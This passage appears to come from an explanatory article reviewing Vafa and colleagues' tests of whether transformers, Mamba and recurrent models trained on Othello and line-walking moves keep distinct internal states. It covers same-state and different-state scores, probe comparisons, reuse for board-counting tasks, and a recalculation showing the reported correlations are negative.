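| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

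The transformer had the lowest scores on the line, although every model's top choice was always legal there. Vafa and colleagues add that all the models did worse on Othello, even though their top choice was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time. The different-state scores were indeed all lower on Othello, but every model except the LSTM had a higher same-state score there than on the line.

Training the transformer on Othello moves didn't improve either measure. A transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.708 for the same state and 0.843 for different states.

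The result on the line is surprising because position is easy to compute: it is 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. This count is much like bracket depth, which probes could read from the first layer of Jiang's transformers. A probe might well find the position in this transformer too. The transformer's low scores would then mean that fine-tuning relied on other features of the sequence.

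A model can have high probe accuracy on Othello and still score low on this test for a similar reason. Researchers train a board probe on many labelled positions, and it uses the labels to find the directions for each square. A model fine-tuned on only 100 examples with random labels could instead rely on the order of the moves, the length of the game or the set of legal moves.

The random labels also make the test hard even for a network with a perfect linear record of the board. Two boards that differ by one disc would have similar vectors, so the network would tend to give them similar answers. Their labels are unrelated, however, so the network scores lower when it fails to separate them. The low different-state scores may therefore partly reflect a tendency to treat similar boards alike, which is often sensible.

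Vafa and colleagues found evidence that the models rely on the set of legal moves by splitting the different-state score by whether the two boards allowed the same moves. Mamba scored 0.485 when they did and 0.729 when they didn't. The transformer scored 0.458 and 0.625, and the other three models had the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong also often allowed the right moves.

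The ranking of the models on Othello isn't stable. With 100 examples, the transformer had a slightly higher same-state score than Mamba, but with 500, Mamba led on both scores (0.654 to 0.578 and 0.864 to 0.853). The test also covered only the first ten moves of the game. It used 210 openings that contained the same moves in different orders and led to the same board, so that models couldn't succeed just by recognising which moves had occurred. The results may not apply to later positions, where discs have changed colour more often.

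In a separate experiment, the models had to learn ordinary functions of the board, such as whether it has more black or white discs. Earlier training on Othello moves helped every architecture.

| Model | Accuracy with random starting weights | Accuracy after training on moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 81.6% | 93.7% |
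| Mamba-2 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

Counting discs of each colour requires information about captures all over the board, so the gains are good evidence that next-move training gives both recurrent models and transformers something they can reuse, even if they don't keep every board distinct.

Vafa and colleagues claim that models with better scores on their test also did better on these new tasks. They base this on correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, which they report without signs. When recalculated from their published scores, the three correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Higher scores went with worse performance, largely because of one outlier, the RNN with random starting weights.
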